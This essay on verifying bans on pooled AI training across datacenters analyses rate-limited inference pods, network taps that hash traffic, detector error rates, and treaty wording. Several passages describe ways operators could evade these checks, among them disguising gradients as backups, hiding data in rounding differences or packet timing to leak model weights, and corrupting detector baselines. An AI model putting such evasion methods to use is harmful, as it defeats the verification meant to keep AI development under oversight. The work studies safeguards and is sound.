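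Grid records don't show how a declared site uses its chips. But Parshall suggests combining them with readings from power meters inside the site, which could reveal electricity going to undeclared chips. This would make it harder to move half of a pooled run out of the inspector's view.

Adding sensors helps less if the same disguise weakens several of them. LoRA training mixed with inference was the hardest case for both chip telemetry and the current probe. A run that escaped telemetry 57 percent of the time and the probe 12 to 52 percent of the time would escape both 7 to 30 percent of the time if the misses were independent. If the same runs escaped both, the figure could be as high as 12 to 52 percent. LoRA also reduces traffic on the link, but it trains so few weights that the model can change only a limited amount, which makes it a poor substitute for pretraining.

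Lawful work can also mislead several sensors at once. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers that only read prompts (prefill) may have a power cycle like that of training. Rahman and Tajdari found that prefill can require almost as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training, so their classifier relies on how the readings change over time. The same servers could send KV caches over the link at rates as high as those of gradient exchange. A company with a separate prefill site might therefore set off both power and traffic-volume alarms, and their agreement would add little evidence that it was training. The one-way flow of the caches could show that it wasn't, but only if the company hadn't padded the link.

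## Rate limits and content checks as substitutes for recognizing traffic

An inspector may not have to work out what encrypted traffic is for. A rate limit could be set so low that pooled training would take far too long, whatever the operator sent. A content check would make the operator open randomly chosen samples of its traffic inside a sealed facility, which would report only whether they matched what the operator had declared. Both methods are still mainly proposals. Their designers also intended them for the boundary around a group of AI chips, so only part of their reasoning applies to a link between sites that is full of storage traffic.

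### From export controls to inference pods

The idea of limiting connections between AI chips comes partly from export control. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a "Fixed Set", in which an exported chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. A buyer could use small groups of chips but couldn't join thousands of them into a training cluster. The chip itself would enforce the restriction, so manufacturers would have to build it in.

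Later proposals moved the limit to ordinary network equipment, which an inspector can add to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of 1 megabit per second for a pod of 128 GPUs, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit between nodes. The most detailed proposal, Lucid Computing's design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, allows each pod 1 gigabit per second.

That limit is a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's, for a pod with only 72 GPUs, which makes it about 1,800 times looser per GPU. Lucid Computing can set such a loose limit because it doesn't rely on bandwidth alone. Its pods also have too little memory to train a model much larger than the ones they serve, and a router sends incoming requests to pods at random, which makes it hard for pods to work together.

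### How the limit is derived

Lucid Computing gives each pod just enough hardware for the largest model that an operator may serve. Its example model has 6 trillion parameters, the company's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. At 1 byte per parameter, the weights take 6 terabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs has 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which leaves room for KV caches.

The next step is to estimate the most traffic such a pod could need. At half its peak speed, the pod can read about 450,000 prompt tokens per second. Text averages about 4 bytes per token, so the prompts come to 1.8 megabytes per second, or 5 to 6 megabytes per second with a generous allowance for encryption and web formatting. Images take more bytes per token and could raise the total to between 30 and 60 megabytes per second. Lucid Computing roughly doubles the highest figure and sets the limit at 125 megabytes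 (1 gigabit) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute.

The estimate of 1 to 2 megabytes per second for outgoing text, at about 100,000 tokens per second, is probably too low. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, wrapped in a formatted message. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), allows 250 bytes per message, which would bring the pod's output to 25 megabytes per second. That is still only a fifth of the limit, so a text service should have plenty of room. The calculation doesn't cover services that generate video.

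### Why a larger model would cost 350 times more

Suppose a developer tries to use these pods to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the one they serve. The first obstacle is memory. The chips have to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state, which Lucid Computing assumes take 8 bytes per parameter in total, or 480 terabytes. A pod has 30.5 terabytes, including the memory attached to its CPUs, so training one copy of the model would need 16 pods.

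DiLoCo doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces traffic between complete copies of a model, and here a single copy has to span 16 pods. The developer would have to use pipeline parallelism across the pods, and each token's intermediate results would cross 15 boundaries in the forward pass and 15 in the backward pass. At about 32 kilobytes per crossing, each token uses about a megabyte of the pods' combined allowance.

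Random routing further increases the traffic a developer has to send, because pods can't contact each other directly and the router chooses where each incoming request goes. If only one pod in 16 holds the next layers, the developer has to send each result 16 times on average before it reaches a pod that can use it. The wasted copies also count against the limits of the pods that receive them.

Lucid Computing combines these effects in one formula:

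slowdown = normal speed × crossings per token × bytes per crossing ÷ (share of useful pods × rate limit)

The table applies it step by step. Speeds are averages per pod.

| Conditions | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 12,000 | None |
| Limit of 1 Gbit/s, 30 crossings per token | 127 | 94 times |
| Random routing added | 8 | About 1,500 times |
| Intermediate results compressed to a quarter of their size | 32 | About 375 times |

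Lucid Computing rounds the last figure down to 350 and calls it a lower bound. Several assumptions in the calculation favor the developer, including perfect overlap between computing and communication and no idle time while the pipeline fills. The fourfold compression is also generous, since researchers have shown compression of this kind only for fine-tuning models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

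A training run that normally takes about 32,000 GPUs three months would take 720,000 GPUs about four years. Lucid Computing values that much GPU time at $50 billion to $100 billion.

An AI research tool produced these estimates for the company. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, but the results depend heavily on the inputs. With eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model, the slowdown falls to a factor of about 140. The more cautious conclusion of the same analysis is that it should be at least 100. A limit of 10 gigabits per second would divide every slowdown by ten.

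### Conditions on the estimate

The routing penalty disappears if the operator can decide which pods share a router. The operator could put the same layers in every pod behind one router, so every random choice would be useful. The slowdown would then fall to a factor of about 90, or about 25 with compression. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, a cheating operator would need 30 to 70 hours to move its training data back into place through the rate limit.

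Protection is also weaker against a model only slightly larger than the frontier model. For a model with 12 trillion parameters, twice the size of the one served, the formula gives a slowdown of about 75 times, assuming the same width and the same share of parameters used per token. The developer would need only four pods per copy.

Most of the argument does not apply to a model that fits in one pod. By the same accounting, a trillion-parameter model takes up 8 terabytes during training, so every pod could hold a full copy. The pods could then use low-communication training. With H at 500, 10-second steps and 4-bit values, each pod would send and receive an average of 0.8 gigabits per second, just under the limit. Random routing would be a much smaller obstacle because every pod needs the same update.

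Lucid Computing excludes models of this size from its estimate but says the router and the limit would still prevent them from training efficiently across many pods. But the 0.8-gigabit figure suggests that at least a few pods could train such a model efficiently. It is unclear how many pods could take part without harming the model, since the main DiLoCo experiment used eight workers and a much smaller model.

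The design also requires pods to run only inference. If a model needs to search the web or run a program, the pod may only output a request, and software elsewhere has to carry it out and return the result as a new prompt. Fine-tuning, direct access to databases and interactive debugging would have to happen outside the pods, on chips that would need some other form of inspection.

Random routing makes ordinary inference less efficient too. Each new message in a conversation will probably reach a different pod, which must reprocess the whole conversation because it lacks the KV cache. Lucid Computing includes this reprocessing in its traffic estimate but says the effect on performance needs more research. Replacing the model in a pod would take about 13 hours at the full rate, compared with 75 days for Llama under Scher and Thiergart's limit.

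Nobody has yet built this system or tried to defeat it. Lucid Computing plans a proof of concept at a partner's cluster, where testers will look for ways around the limits.

### Moving the limit to a whole site

An inspector might prefer one limit on the link between two sites to thousands of limits inside them. But this choice would remove the obstacles that make the 1-gigabit limit effective. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 1,390 pods, so the same allowance per pod adds up to 1.39 terabits per second. Together, its pods also have enough high-bandwidth memory to hold 39 copies of the 60-trillion-parameter model in training.

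The limit that makes training 350 times slower when applied around each pod might not slow it at all when applied only around each site, because the developer can keep the pipeline inside the site and send only weight differences over the link. With H at 100, 10-second steps and 4-bit values, the 60-trillion-parameter run would average 240 gigabits per second each way, about a sixth of the allowance. Even with 2-second steps, it would stay within the allowance.

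Commercial traffic would require an even higher limit. The petabyte-a-day backup would use the combined allowance of 93 pods. KV cache traffic is a bigger problem, because 10,000 chips processing prompts for another site could send about 13 times as much as the per-pod limit would allow. An operator would have to stop splitting inference between sites, or the inspector would have to raise the limit enough to let low-communication training through.

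Leaving the limits on the pods works better, because those limits apply wherever the traffic goes. Storage servers are outside the pods, so a company could copy databases between sites at full speed without giving its AI chips any more bandwidth. The inspector wouldn't need to restrict the link itself, as long as every large group of AI chips at both sites was behind a limit. KV caches still couldn't move between pods quickly, since even a group of eight chips can produce three times as much cache traffic as the limit allows for 72 chips.

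### Recording hashes of the traffic

A content check lets the operator keep its fast connections but makes it account for what it sends. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. One uses network taps to copy data exchanged between chips and compares it with the work the operator has declared. The others include security features inside chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, and whistleblower programs.

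*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for taps at the edge of a site. The tap computes a hash of each group of packets. A hash is a short string of bits that acts as a fingerprint, since changing even one bit of the data gives a completely different hash. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original traffic.

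Later, the inspector can choose any hash and challenge the operator to produce the data behind it. The operator sends that data to a sealed facility, along with a record of the prompts and model that produced it. Computers there check that the data matches the recorded hash, run the same model on the same prompts, and compare the output with the data. The facility reports only whether everything matched.

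In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to keep track of which answers each hash covers so it can send both prompts to the facility when the inspector asks about the first hash.

Checking content against declared files gives much stronger evidence than metadata does. If an operator disguised gradients as a backup, the traffic's volume and timing might look ordinary, but the data wouldn't match the files the operator had declared. Padding wouldn't hide the mismatch if the tap was placed before the padding equipment.

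The inspector doesn't have to check everything. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the chance of catching at least one false record when a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1 percent of records are false, about 2,300 checks give a 90 percent chance of finding one, however large the site is. Pooled training could be a much smaller share of the traffic on a big commercial link. The trillion-parameter run with an exchange at every step would use one ten-thousandth of a full 16-petabit link, so the inspector would need about 23,000 checks. If the run exchanged 4-bit values only once every 100 steps (H = 100), the number would rise to about 9 million.

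Those figures assume that records cover equal amounts of data and that a check always detects a false record. Nine million checks may be feasible, since Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. An inspector could also check more often where the metadata looked suspicious.

### What the taps would cost

Taps should be cheap at the edge of a site that only serves AI models. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs sends less than 1 gigabit per second to the outside world, and a site with 200,000 GPUs about 600 gigabits per second. Hardware for 100 times that much traffic would cost $885,000, about 0.01 percent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a datacenter of that size built by xAI.

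The estimate covers only materials and leaves out guards, cameras and other physical security. It is also based on inference traffic, and Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the edge of an AI datacenter. Most of the traffic on a link between two cloud sites could be something other than inference. Taps for the 16 petabits per second between a pair of Meta's AI regions would cost about $240 million at the same price per bit. That is 2.5 percent of the cost of Colossus 1, although a site with such a fast link would probably cost far more to build.

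Tapping the networks inside a site that connect chips to each other and to storage would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the site itself. Recording all the traffic between chips isn't practical, so Cankaya suggests attaching an optical splitter to every fiber and using a switch to select one at a time at random. The operator wouldn't know which fiber the inspector was recording. Equipment to sample 0.01 percent of the traffic would cost around $25,000 for a unit of 256 GPUs that costs about $12 million.

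The operator also has to keep the original data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inference site with 100,000 GPUs would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year, which would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives to store. They assume one token per packet, the least efficient format, so a real site could need far less storage.

Storage is a much bigger obstacle on a fast link. Keeping a year's traffic in one direction at 1.6 terabits per second would take about 6,300 petabytes, or €113 million of drives at the same price. For a full 16-petabit link, the drives would cost more than €1 trillion. An operator wouldn't need a second copy of files it already stores if it could reproduce the exact packets that carried them. But developers normally discard gradients, so the operator would have to save them or repeat the training step.

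### Unsolved steps in content checks

Re-running the work is useful only if it gives the same result. AI chips round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that the operator can solve this by recording the hardware, software, model weights, division of work among chips and batch size. Cankaya and colleagues also point to DeepSeek, which has released software that makes inference exactly repeatable with reportedly little loss of speed.

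If the facility has to tolerate small differences, an operator could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences could carry about 0.1 bits per token. A site with 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then send out 40 megabits of hidden data per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

Forty megabits per second is only 1% of what the trillion-parameter pooled training run needs with H at 100 and 4-bit values. But the same channel could carry the text of rollouts, which is far smaller than gradients, and the design does not limit hidden messages coming into a site. The design could therefore be much better at stopping two sites from sharing gradients than at stopping one from secretly generating rollouts for the other.

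The operator could also hide data in packet headers or in the exact timing of packets. Cankaya and colleagues propose blocking this with a device that overwrites unused header fields and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Other researchers have built similar devices that handle 100 gigabits per second, but those designs assume that only one party needs to trust the device, and an agreement would need a device that both parties trust.

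Encryption also limits content checks. The operator can give the facility the keys to its own encryption after a session ends, but some chips hold keys that even the company running them can't access, and cloud customers may encrypt files before uploading them. The facility could confirm that the operator had copied an encrypted file correctly, but not that the file contained customer data. An operator could therefore store encrypted weight differences as a customer's file and copy them to the other site as a backup.

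Cankaya notes that a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software, rather than cheating, could cause a failed check. If inspectors treat every failed check as a violation, false alarms could destroy the agreement, but if they routinely excuse failed checks, a cheater can claim a malfunction. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate. Nobody yet knows how often such faults would occur.

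Baker and colleagues list several of these steps as open research problems, including how to show from the captured data that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared. They conclude that states could eventually rely on such checks, but that technical methods can probably be evaded until research makes substantial progress.

### Coarse measures and training across sites

Cankaya argues that inspectors can't learn enough about what an operator is doing from the total computing power used in training or the split between training and inference. An agreement might allow only approved models, ban certain uses or require developers to report every model they train. An inspector who knew only that a site spent 30 percent of its time on training couldn't check any of these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify each pass through a model.

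A rule against pooled training is simpler than those examples, and a rate limit can support it without identifying any particular model. But the objection still applies, because a content check can show whether two sites are training one model or two, while neither chip telemetry nor the share of time spent on training can.

Training is also harder to monitor with taps than inference. As Cankaya explains, a pod of a few hundred chips can serve a model by itself, so the tap only has to handle prompts, answers and files. A large training run connects many pods, so the inspector must either put the boundary around the entire run or tap the very fast connections inside it.

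Cankaya considers training across datacenters a difficult edge case for this kind of system. The links carry enormous volumes, and a cable hundreds of kilometers long is hard to guard. Cankaya suggests sealing each site separately and randomly sampling the fibers between them. With taps at both ends, an inspector could also compare hashes to confirm that data leaving one site arrived unchanged at the other. But the hashes would still match if someone along the route sent a copy to a third site.

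Cankaya expects larger datacenters to make training across sites mostly unnecessary. That may be true without an agreement, but an agreement that limited each site's computing power would give developers a reason to connect several sites, so this difficult case could become one of the most important.

### Secrecy, readiness and trust

Rate limits reveal much less than content checks because the equipment only has to count bytes. Lucid Computing notes that the inspector needs neither the model's weights nor any decrypted user data. A content check sends only hashes outside the site, but the original data has to enter a facility where some of the computers belong to the inspector. Cankaya would place this facility inside the operator's datacenter and use at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. No result would leave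 the facility until all the sets agreed on it.

Even hashes can leak information if they cover too little data. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable message, the inspector could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

Rate limits are closer to being ready because they use standard network equipment and don't require repeatable calculations. Their main drawback is probably that they make the pods less flexible, and Lucid Computing gives no overall estimate of this loss. The company presents its design as a first phase, to be followed by taps and re-running.

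The components of a content check are also familiar. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But Cankaya and colleagues have tested part of their design only in a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months. A version for a commercial link would have to run at least thousands of times faster. It would also have to account for storage traffic, which their design for inference sites doesn't cover.

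Neither approach requires both sides to trust the same chip. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could build its own rate limiter and install the two in series, so the stricter limit always applies. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters so the operator can see everything the tap sends to the inspector. The operator can compute the same hashes and check that nothing else has left the site.

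The inspector still has to trust that no hidden cable or radio bypasses the equipment. Lucid Computing calls for cameras, sealed server enclosures and surprise inspections, while Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else will secure the building. Both designs therefore require far more access to the operator's property than tapping a fiber outside the site would.

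## Writing a link rule that permits commercial traffic and bars pooled training

The agreement's drafters have to define pooled training, because better measurements can't settle what counts as it. An inspector who opened a sample of traffic and found a set of model weights would still need a definition to tell a lawful release from an unlawful update. The drafters also have to decide what happens after a detector flags a link, because most flags could be wrong.

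### Links in recent treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include limits on bandwidth or latency. None of its policy categories is a rule about what an operator may use a link for.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to such a rule, because it treats chips as one cluster if their owner has networked them "to perform workloads together", whatever the speed of the link. Owners may keep groups smaller than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, but only if they don't join them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

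The draft also counts a group of chips as a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues for this test because 50 older A100 chips have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but three times the memory, so each site can hold a larger model. It estimates that the memory test would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 operations by about half.

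Link speed alone is a poor way to define a cluster. US reporting rules of 2023 and 2024 covered large clusters connected at over 300 gigabits per second, but the trillion-parameter run with an exchange every 100 steps needs only 16 gigabits per second.

Scher and colleagues would also ban any training run above 10^24 operations, however many sites it uses. A large pooled run would therefore already be illegal under their treaty, and inspectors would need link traffic only to help find it. A separate link rule matters more in an agreement that limits the size of each site but not the size of each run, because without one it would be legal to join two lawful sites.

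A ban on all training would be simpler to enforce than a ban on pooled training alone, because any gradient exchange would be a violation and the inspector wouldn't have to work out whether two sites were training one model or two. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this approach alone. Checking permitted training is harder, but it would let some training continue.

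### The barred act

For an agreement that limits sites, the central clause might read:

> An operator may not use AI chips at more than one site to compute updates to the same model, or to generate output for those updates with successive versions of the model, if the chips together exceed the limit for one site. Combining separately trained weights counts as an update. The rule applies whether the sites exchange data directly or through servers, storage or another company.

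Gradient exchange is the clearest violation. The clause avoids the word "gradient" because a developer using DiLoCo could truthfully say that its sites exchange only weight differences, never gradients. It also sets no minimum number of exchanges, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by training two copies for months and averaging them once at the end. The clause includes its last sentence because Decoupled DiLoCo sends its updates through ordinary servers and Composer 2 used a shared storage folder.

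Rollouts are harder to write a rule for. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating rollouts did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster. If the rule ignored rollouts, a developer could keep its training site within the limit and do most of the computing elsewhere. But a rule that covered every answer later used for training would also apply to a company that serves customers at one site and trains on their conversations at another.

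The clause therefore depends on whether the site generated the output for use in the updates, and whether it kept receiving new versions of the model. Purpose is difficult to prove, so the drafters could add a presumption based on how often new versions arrive. At its pace in one experiment, INTELLECT-2 would produce about 458 versions a week, far more than a company would release commercially. A threshold of one new version a day would separate these cases, but it would also catch a recommendation service that updates its model every hour, so the operator of such a service would need a way to rebut the presumption.

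Sending new weights back to the rollout site should count as pooled training only when it is part of this loop. Sending the same file to a site that serves customers is lawful.

A link rule probably shouldn't cover training data written by another model. A developer can buy such data or carry it on disks, and the model that wrote it needn't receive any updates. If an agreement does restrict synthetic data, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could run AI-text detectors on the training data. Without coverage in the link rule, a second site could spend months producing data for the first. Counting that work toward a limit on the run's total computation would address this better than monitoring the link.

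A similar choice arises when one site trains a model for a month and sends a checkpoint to another site, which continues the run. Only one site works on the model at any time, so the model gets no more computing power per day than a single site could lawfully provide. The rule needs to cover this handoff if it limits total computation, but not if it only limits site size, and to enforce a limit on total computation, inspectors would have to add up the work at both sites.

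| Act | Should the link rule bar it? | Permitted traffic that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient exchange | Yes | Some two-way replication, for short periods |
| Periodic weight averaging | Yes | Two sites storing each other's checkpoints |
| Rollouts sent to a training site | Yes, if they come from successive versions of the model in training | Answers to users, request logs |
| New weights sent back | Yes, as part of the same loop | Release of a finished model |
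| Training data made by another model | No | Any other text dataset |
| Checkpoint moved so a second site continues | Only under a limit on total computation | A backup |

For example, the clause's size condition exempts a university that trains a small model across two campuses. Some gradient exchange is therefore lawful, so even a perfect detector of training traffic would flag permitted runs. Requiring operators to register small pooled runs in advance would resolve most of these false alarms.

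### Error rates across 2,000 links

Suppose an inspector monitors 2,000 links, and operators use 5 of them for pooled training. The detector catches 95 percent of pooled training and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted links:

correct flags = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

false flags = 1,995 × 0.01 = 19.95

The detector flags about 25 links, and about 20 of them are false alarms. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, it flags about 65, of which 60 are false alarms.

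| False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.75 | 19.95 | 81% |
| 3% | 4.75 | 59.85 | 93% |

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.24 percent for half the flags to be correct. Nobody has measured either error rate on working datacenter links. The 3 percent figure is close to the rate Rahman and Tajdari found for chip readings, and a detector limited to encrypted traffic could well do worse.

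Computer-security teams know this problem as the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were connected to a real attack. Pooled training might be just as rare among datacenter links, especially if the agreement deters most operators.

#### When a second look helps

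If errors are independent, requiring two flags from separate periods removes nearly all the false ones. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, the expected number of compliant links flagged twice is 1,995 × 0.01², or 0.2, while the detector still catches 4.5 of the 5 violating links on average. With a 3 percent rate, the expected number of compliant links flagged twice rises to about 1.8.

Repeat tests can clear links that were flagged through accidents of timing, such as two unrelated backups that happened to run in opposite directions one week. They don't help when a link's ordinary traffic misleads the detector. For example, two sites that store each other's checkpoints will look suspicious every month. If half of the 20 false flags had causes like this, about 10 compliant links would fail every repeat test and still outnumber the violating links two to one.

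Such errors would also come in groups. If one cloud company used the same backup software on 400 links, a single mistake in the detector could flag all of them.

If the inspector acts on any single flag, repeated testing makes the false alarm problem worse. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, twelve independent monthly tests would flag about 227 innocent links at least once.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electrical current of one Nvidia H200 and built a detector using only recordings of declared work, such as inference and idle time. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive readings looked unlike those recordings. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

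When the recordings left out idle time, however, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Watching for longer wouldn't have corrected this. The experiment used one chip and a small model, so its error rates don't carry over to links, but a link detector based on an incomplete sample of normal traffic would probably fail in the same way.

A second check on a flagged link is useful if it would fail for different reasons than the first. For example, if traffic measurements suggest that a link carries gradient exchange but chip readings show that one of the sites did no training that week, the inspector can dismiss the flag. Another month of traffic measurements might add nothing, because they could repeat the same error.

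### What a flag should mean in law

#### Proof of a violation

Treating a flag as proof would make enforcement fast and cheap, because inspectors wouldn't need to enter a building or read anyone's data, and an operator couldn't delay the case by arguing over access. Automatic penalties might also deter cheating.

But with the 1 percent detector, the agreement would punish about four innocent operators for every guilty one. Requiring repeated flags would spare some of the innocent operators, but those with persistently unusual traffic would keep being flagged. Metadata also can't establish some elements of the offense, such as whether two sites trained the same model or why a site generated a piece of text.

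Wrongly stopping service could be very damaging. Google's target of 99.99 percent availability for search-advertising traffic allows about 53 minutes of interruption a year. If the traffic had no other route, cutting a link for five days would use up about 137 years of that allowance. Powering off the AI chips and leaving the link open would be a less damaging penalty, because storage and other services could continue, though customers would still lose the AI services.

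The draft by Scher and colleagues allows governments to respond to "credible evidence" of prohibited development with measures that include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, so much more than lost business is at stake. A drafter who borrows from that text should state that traffic metadata alone is never enough evidence for such a response.

#### A trigger for inspection

An inspection program can tolerate many more false alarms than a court can. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, about one inspection in five would find a violation, and at 3 percent, about one in 14. Both would be good results for visits that might otherwise be random. Inspectors could look for evidence that metadata can't provide, such as job records, matching checkpoints at both sites, or software configured to combine the sites' updates.

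Scher and colleagues' draft treaty already sets a lower standard for inspections, requiring only "credible information". Once the treaty's governing council approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either could block an inspection. The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country. If all 2,000 links were in one country, a single round of testing at a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce more flags than inspectors could follow up in a year, and a round at 3 percent would produce enough for over three years.

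That quota matters less for declared AI sites, where the draft already provides for continuous on-site checks. Inspectors there could respond to a flag by asking for the relevant records. They would need to ask at both ends of the link at once, because a developer using a method like Decoupled DiLoCo could drop one site from the run and continue training at the other.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates challenge inspections as moderately effective and internet traffic monitoring as having very low effectiveness. The traffic monitoring rating applies to many small, hidden sites, each sending less than 40 megabits per second over an ordinary internet connection, so it is weaker evidence about a dedicated link between two large sites whose locations the inspector already knows.

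An inspector who enters a cloud site to examine one training job may also learn about the cloud provider's customers, hardware and unreleased products. A rival government might welcome a high false alarm rate, because each alarm would give it another reason to inspect.

#### A duty to explain

The rule could instead require the operator to explain flagged traffic. The operator knows far more about the traffic than the inspector and can often clear up a mistake by producing a backup schedule or storage log. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. Flagged links could go through a similar process.

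Company records would make it harder for operators to give false explanations of a link's traffic. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the chip hours, model and type of work for every job in a database. If an operator said that a link carried KV caches, for example, the logs should show inference at both ends. Dean and Larsen designed the database to measure how companies divide their computing power, and they argue that a basic version would not be robust enough against cheating.

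An honest operator may be unable to explain its traffic because it can't prove that its customers' encrypted files contain no weight differences. An operator hiding a training run can prepare a plausible backup schedule before the run begins.

The explanation may also reveal more than an inspection would. Under the draft treaty, the technical body must pass everything it receives to both the American and Chinese governments. An American company that explained its customers' replication traffic would therefore also be explaining it to China. A link rule would need stricter limits on who sees the explanation.

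The draft requires operators to power off AI hardware if inspectors can't adequately verify its use, so a failed explanation could lead to a shutdown. That would be a severe default today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that don't yet exist at the standard that governance requires. David (in Somerville) likewise expects, in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting datacenters down.

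A more proportionate rule would have the operator explain a flag, send inspectors if the explanation was unsatisfactory, and allow penalties based only on evidence from the inspection. Suppose operators could explain 16 of the 20 false flags, and none of the guilty operators had a convincing cover story. Inspectors would then visit about nine links and find violations at more than half of them. Guilty operators with good cover stories would avoid inspection, so inspectors should also check a random sample of the links whose explanations they accepted.

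Operators would also need a way to appeal. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns that false alarms in mass screening of air passengers can violate the right to an effective judicial remedy. It recommends publishing the system's false alarm rate, which would be sensible to require for a link detector too.

### Registered flows, storage links and model loading

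Operators could avoid some false flags by declaring their normal traffic. A register could list the endpoints, purpose, direction, schedule and maximum volume of each recurring flow, and the inspector would then investigate traffic that didn't match an entry. The content-checking design by Cankaya and colleagues goes further by requiring the operator to match recorded traffic to declared work.

A register has an advantage over a detector trained on examples of cheating, because the inspector doesn't have to predict every disguise. Kimpson makes this argument for chip readings, where a disguised workload has to resemble the particular work the operator declared. For links, the inspector would need flow records or some other way to separate the streams inside an encrypted tunnel. The register would also have to be automatic, since Baidu's network alone carried over a thousand large copying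 jobs in a week.

A cheating operator could corrupt the register from the start. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 18 readings of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. The monitor still raised no alarms on declared work, so nothing looked wrong. On a link, an operator could similarly run pooled training while the inspector recorded a "normal" backup.

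Inspectors could test the detector by sending known training traffic over the link. Kimpson ran the equivalent test on the chip, and one faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of known training, compared with 100 percent for a working one. But the test did not detect the corruption caused by those 18 readings, because the corrupted monitor still flagged over 99 percent of undisguised training. Inspectors would therefore need to include disguised training in the traffic they send.

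Putting storage traffic on separate links would remove the largest source of confusion. Backups and database copies would use fiber that ends at storage servers, and the AI chips would have their own link, which would carry much less commercial traffic. Scher and colleagues ask governments to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, which would encourage this separation, though they concede that it isn't strictly necessary and could be inconvenient.

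The operator would have to pay for extra equipment and perhaps extra fiber. The rule would also have to cover traffic between the storage servers and the AI chips inside each site. Otherwise a developer could write weight differences to storage at one site, copy them over the storage link and load them into the chips at the other.

An exception for model loading needs similar care, because two permitted transfers in opposite directions can amount to one round of weight averaging. With 10-second training steps, letting each site send the other a full model once an hour would allow an exchange every 360 steps, more often than the every 500 steps used in the main DiLoCo experiment. A daily allowance would force the sites to train alone for 8,640 steps between exchanges, more than four times the longest interval tested in the DiLoCo paper, 2,000 steps.

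The exception should limit the number and direction of transfers, rather than total bytes, and require each file to match a registered model release. A byte limit would be weaker because weight differences at 4 bits per value take up a quarter as much data as a full 16-bit model. A daily allowance big enough for one model each way would therefore permit four exchanges of weight differences a day, or one every 2,160 steps.

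### Comcast and BitTorrent

Comcast, a large US internet provider, once tried to manage traffic according to what it was used for. In 2007, customers complained that they couldn't use BitTorrent and other peer-to-peer programs, which let people send files directly to one another. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tested the network and concluded that Comcast was targeting customers who uploaded files this way (Ide, 2008, *FCC Finds Comcast’s Network Management Practices Violate FCC Policy*). Comcast replied that it had only delayed some traffic to protect service for everyone else.

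The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, ruled against Comcast in August 2008. The FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, said Comcast had "arbitrarily picked an application" and had made the harm worse by not telling customers (PBS, 2008). The commission ordered Comcast to disclose its practices and stop them by the end of the year, but it imposed no fine, according to Next TV's *FCC*.

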